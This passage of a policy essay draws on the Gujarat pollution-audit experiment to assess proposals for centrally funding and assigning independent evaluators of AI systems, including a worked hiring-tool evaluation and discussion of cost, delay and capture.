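Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some factories in the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of readings for particulate matter (soot and dust) as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of these readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. A reading just below the limit attracts little attention, and an auditor can write one down without measuring anything.

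Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers found it. In the reformed system, the difference was about five points. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed one, so better auditors volunteering for the reform can't alone explain the improvement.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. But the original study found a clear fall only for water. The average also depends on a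 few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. An honest report was most likely to bring these factories a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

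### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. The experiment therefore does not show that central payment or random assignment would work alone, and there is reason to doubt that either would. If factories still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would win more work even if a central fund paid them. And if nobody checked the readings, an auditor could accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

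The bonus started a year later than the other parts, so the researchers could estimate its effect separately. Pollution readings from auditors in the reformed system fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks helped, since auditors in the old system reported more accurately when engineers had recently re-checked one of their factories.

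Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in 2015. 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the study, says the revised scheme cited the study's findings. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment but left the fees to later guidelines. The rules still mention audits that a company assigns itself, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in how they allocate authority.

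### Applying the result to AI

Auditors of AI companies may face similar incentives, but applying the result to them is an inference. An engineer can go back to a factory chimney, measure the same pollutant in the same units and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some AI findings can be checked in a similar way; for example, a second firm could recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates from the same records.

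No such check exists for METR's judgement that the risk from misaligned models is low. If two careful evaluators disagreed about it, nobody could tell which had earned the bonus. Paying evaluators to agree with a re-checker might encourage them all to use the same flawed method. For these risks, an AI scheme could copy the random assignment and central payment, but not the accuracy checks that may have made them effective.

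Re-checks are also a weaker deterrent when an evaluator does only a few jobs. If each report had an independent one-in-five chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI evaluator that softened three reports would have a 49% chance. An AI scheme would therefore need to re-check a larger share of reports.

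### Rating agencies and company auditors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate securities, including ones backed by risky mortgages. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. The government had recognised these agencies, so recognising evaluators is not enough if clients can still shop around for a better rating.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The agencies may also have honestly misjudged the housing market, but that would not explain why the two teams differed in accuracy.

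The United States took a different approach to company accounts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, reviews parts of the audits and can fine the auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board. Public companies must pay fees to support it, but they still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the commission had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

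The board is therefore a precedent for funding an overseer through compulsory fees, but the Gujarat experiment is a closer precedent for a fund that pays the evaluators themselves.

### A federal clearinghouse

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that a central body assign AI auditors too. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), they call for a federal clearinghouse that accredits private auditors against minimum standards and matches them with audits. AI companies that opt in would pay fees to fund the system, and this steady funding would help new auditing firms enter the market.

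The two authors argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. They therefore propose that private auditors examine the models and that the government oversee the auditors. But the clearinghouse would be federal too, so an administration that could pressure an agency to approve a model might also pressure the clearinghouse to stop assigning a strict auditor.

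An opt-in fee is probably easier to enact than a compulsory one, but companies that expect bad results have the most reason not to join, a choice Gujarat's factories did not have. Unless the clearinghouse offered members something valuable, such as access to government contracts, it might mainly examine companies that were already careful.

Voluntary funds also raise antitrust concerns when competitors pool their money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that an independent manager can ease these concerns. It also calls for clear eligibility criteria for assessors and for a second person to check important decisions, since funding alone does not make an assessment reliable.

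### Separate bodies and a compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory and divide the work among several bodies. All four work for Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights, evaluation firms that could gain steady work from a compulsory fund. Two of them also organise a project on testing AI in real use, which the paper recommends as a research priority. They know the practical problems well but have a reason to be optimistic about the costs.

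Under their plan, legislators would decide which uses of AI need an independent evaluation, and a standards body would write the criteria. The other tasks would be divided as follows:

- An oversight body designates evaluators and inspects their work.
- A certification body examines individual evaluators.
- Validation institutions test whether the methods work.
- A fund administrator collects fees, assigns evaluators and pays them.
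- An arbitration authority settles disputes over access, while a panel of other designated evaluators reviews disputed findings.

The separation is incomplete because the fund administrator would operate under the oversight body, though it would have its own governance. Neither AI companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

The fund would have separate accounts for evaluations, a reserve, new methods and evaluators, public reporting, and administration. The reserve would pay for retests, investigations of incidents, and attempts to reproduce earlier findings. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.

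Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows the reason for making payment compulsory. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and the board's members have contracts with the trust, not the company. But the board still depends on Meta to add money when the trust runs low.

### One evaluation, from fee to publication

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants for a chain of care homes, and that the law requires an evaluation. The tool uses another company's language model. Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, the evaluation could go like this:

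1. **Fee.** The fund administrator charges the companies in advance, according to how much work the evaluation needs. A publicly accountable body has approved the fee scale.
2. **Assignment.** Three designated evaluators submit plans with their questions, methods, data needs and prices. An allocation committee, engaged by the fund administrator, rejects one that has no experience with hiring. It uses a published rotation to choose between the other two. The vendor may object to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but cannot choose the evaluator.
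3. **Access dispute.** The evaluator asks for six months of rankings. The vendor says they would reveal trade secrets and offers 500 records of its own choosing. The arbitration authority decides that the evaluator may examine all the rankings on a secure computer but may not copy them.
4. **Finding.** The evaluator finds that the tool recommended 200 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 140 of 1,000 in another. The impact ratio is 0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 0.70, below the four-fifths guideline. The vendor and the oversight body receive the full report.
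5. **Disputed finding.** The vendor argues that the evaluator wrongly combined two jobs. A panel of other evaluators, selected by the fund administrator and paid from the reserve, recalculates the rates for each job and upholds the finding.
6. **Retest.** The vendor stops the tool from penalising gaps in employment. The evaluator tests the new version, which recommends 190 and 165 of 1,000 applicants, a ratio of 0.87. It also checks that the change has not harmed other groups.
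7. **Publication.** The evaluator publishes the overall result, the evaluation boundary and the limitations. The oversight body may later inspect the evaluator's work.

The fund administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the final report. It never sees the findings, so it cannot reward a favourable one. Other audiences receive different amounts of detail:

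| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Evaluated company and oversight body | The full report on the evaluated system |
| Regulator or court | The full report, when the case needs corrective action |
| Arbitration authority or review panel | The parts that concern the dispute |
| Developer and deployer, when both supply evidence | Findings about their own systems, without the other's confidential information |
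| Insurers and buyers | Findings relevant to their use of the system |
| Standards, certification and validation bodies, and policymakers | Anonymous results combined from many evaluations |
| Public | A statement of the result, boundary and limitations, plus combined results |

This protects trade secrets while giving an insurer or employer more than a pass or fail result. An applicant might learn less than in New York, where employers must publish the ratios. The public statement could report that the corrected tool passed without mentioning the ratio of 0.70 that affected earlier applicants. Requiring evaluators to publish the main figures from before and after a correction would disclose such ratios without exposing how the tool works.

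### Cost, delay and the shortage of evaluators

Central assignment and proper audits both cost money. Gujarat's old audits were cheap partly because auditors skipped the sampling. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including some of the cost of reducing pollution, and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. No such calculation is available for AI, where the benefits of better evaluation are much harder to value.

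There is precedent for making the companies pay, as American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of new medicines since 1992. The number of separate bodies is a more serious problem. Connecticut will approve at most five evaluators in its pilot, and building almost as many institutions to support them would make little sense. Existing agencies or professional bodies could take on several of these tasks, provided that the people who assign evaluators don't also settle disputes about their work.

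The procedure could also be slow. If bidding took two weeks, the access dispute four, testing six, the disputed finding four and the retest two, the hiring case would last 18 weeks. A leading developer might release two new models in that time. The clearinghouse would avoid some of this delay by assigning an accredited auditor directly, but it would still have to deal with disputes over access.

Assigning an evaluator to a company for several years would take less time than holding a competition for every evaluation. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields, where an auditor must first learn how the client works. A fixed end date would limit how close the evaluator and the company could become.

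The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. In Gujarat, 42 auditing firms were active in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Their measurements were also fairly standard. For a test of whether an AI model could help make a biological weapon, there may be only one or two suitable evaluators, in which case random assignment would make little difference.

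NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* had already called for more investment in training, including applied statistics, to close the gap between supply and demand. Both proposals would use the fees to help new evaluators start work, which should increase the supply over time. Central assignment could begin sooner in areas with more evaluation firms, such as statistical audits of hiring tools.

### Capture and the freedom to choose

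If a single fund assigns evaluators, a company that can no longer choose a lenient one may lobby for lenient people to run the fund. The Gujarat experiment did not test this risk, because the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves. Duflo and colleagues also acknowledge that over a longer period the engineers who re-checked the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors.

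Gujarat has since reduced the room for favouritism by having software assign auditors at random, according to J-PAL. The allocation committee that Kalkar and colleagues propose would have more discretion, because it would weigh evaluators' expertise and past work. That discretion is useful when an evaluation needs rare skills, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby the committee. The committee could keep much of Gujarat's protection against favouritism by excluding unqualified bidders and then drawing lots among the rest.

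Kalkar and colleagues also propose that independent auditors check the fund's accounts every year and publish the results. These safeguards are stronger than those in the American laws on independent verification, since Illinois lets developers choose their own auditors. But the review panel would consist of evaluators who compete with the one under review or may need a favourable review from it later. Adding a few experts who do not bid for the fund's work would make the panel more credible.

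Not letting a company choose its evaluator also has a drawback, because the company may know which firm understands its system best. A badly matched evaluator could miss a fault that a specialist would have noticed. Kalkar and colleagues' plan deals with this fairly well, because the committee must consider expertise and the company can object to an unqualified evaluator.

Evaluators would lose some freedom as well. They could decide which evaluations to bid for, but the plan has no obvious source of money for investigations that no regulator or legislator had thought to require. METR's work inside Anthropic is valuable partly because METR can pursue its own questions. Neither proposal needs to prohibit such work, but if the fund became evaluators' main source of income, few could afford to do it. Setting aside part of the fund for investigations that evaluators propose would help, as long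 as the companies under investigation had no say in the choice.
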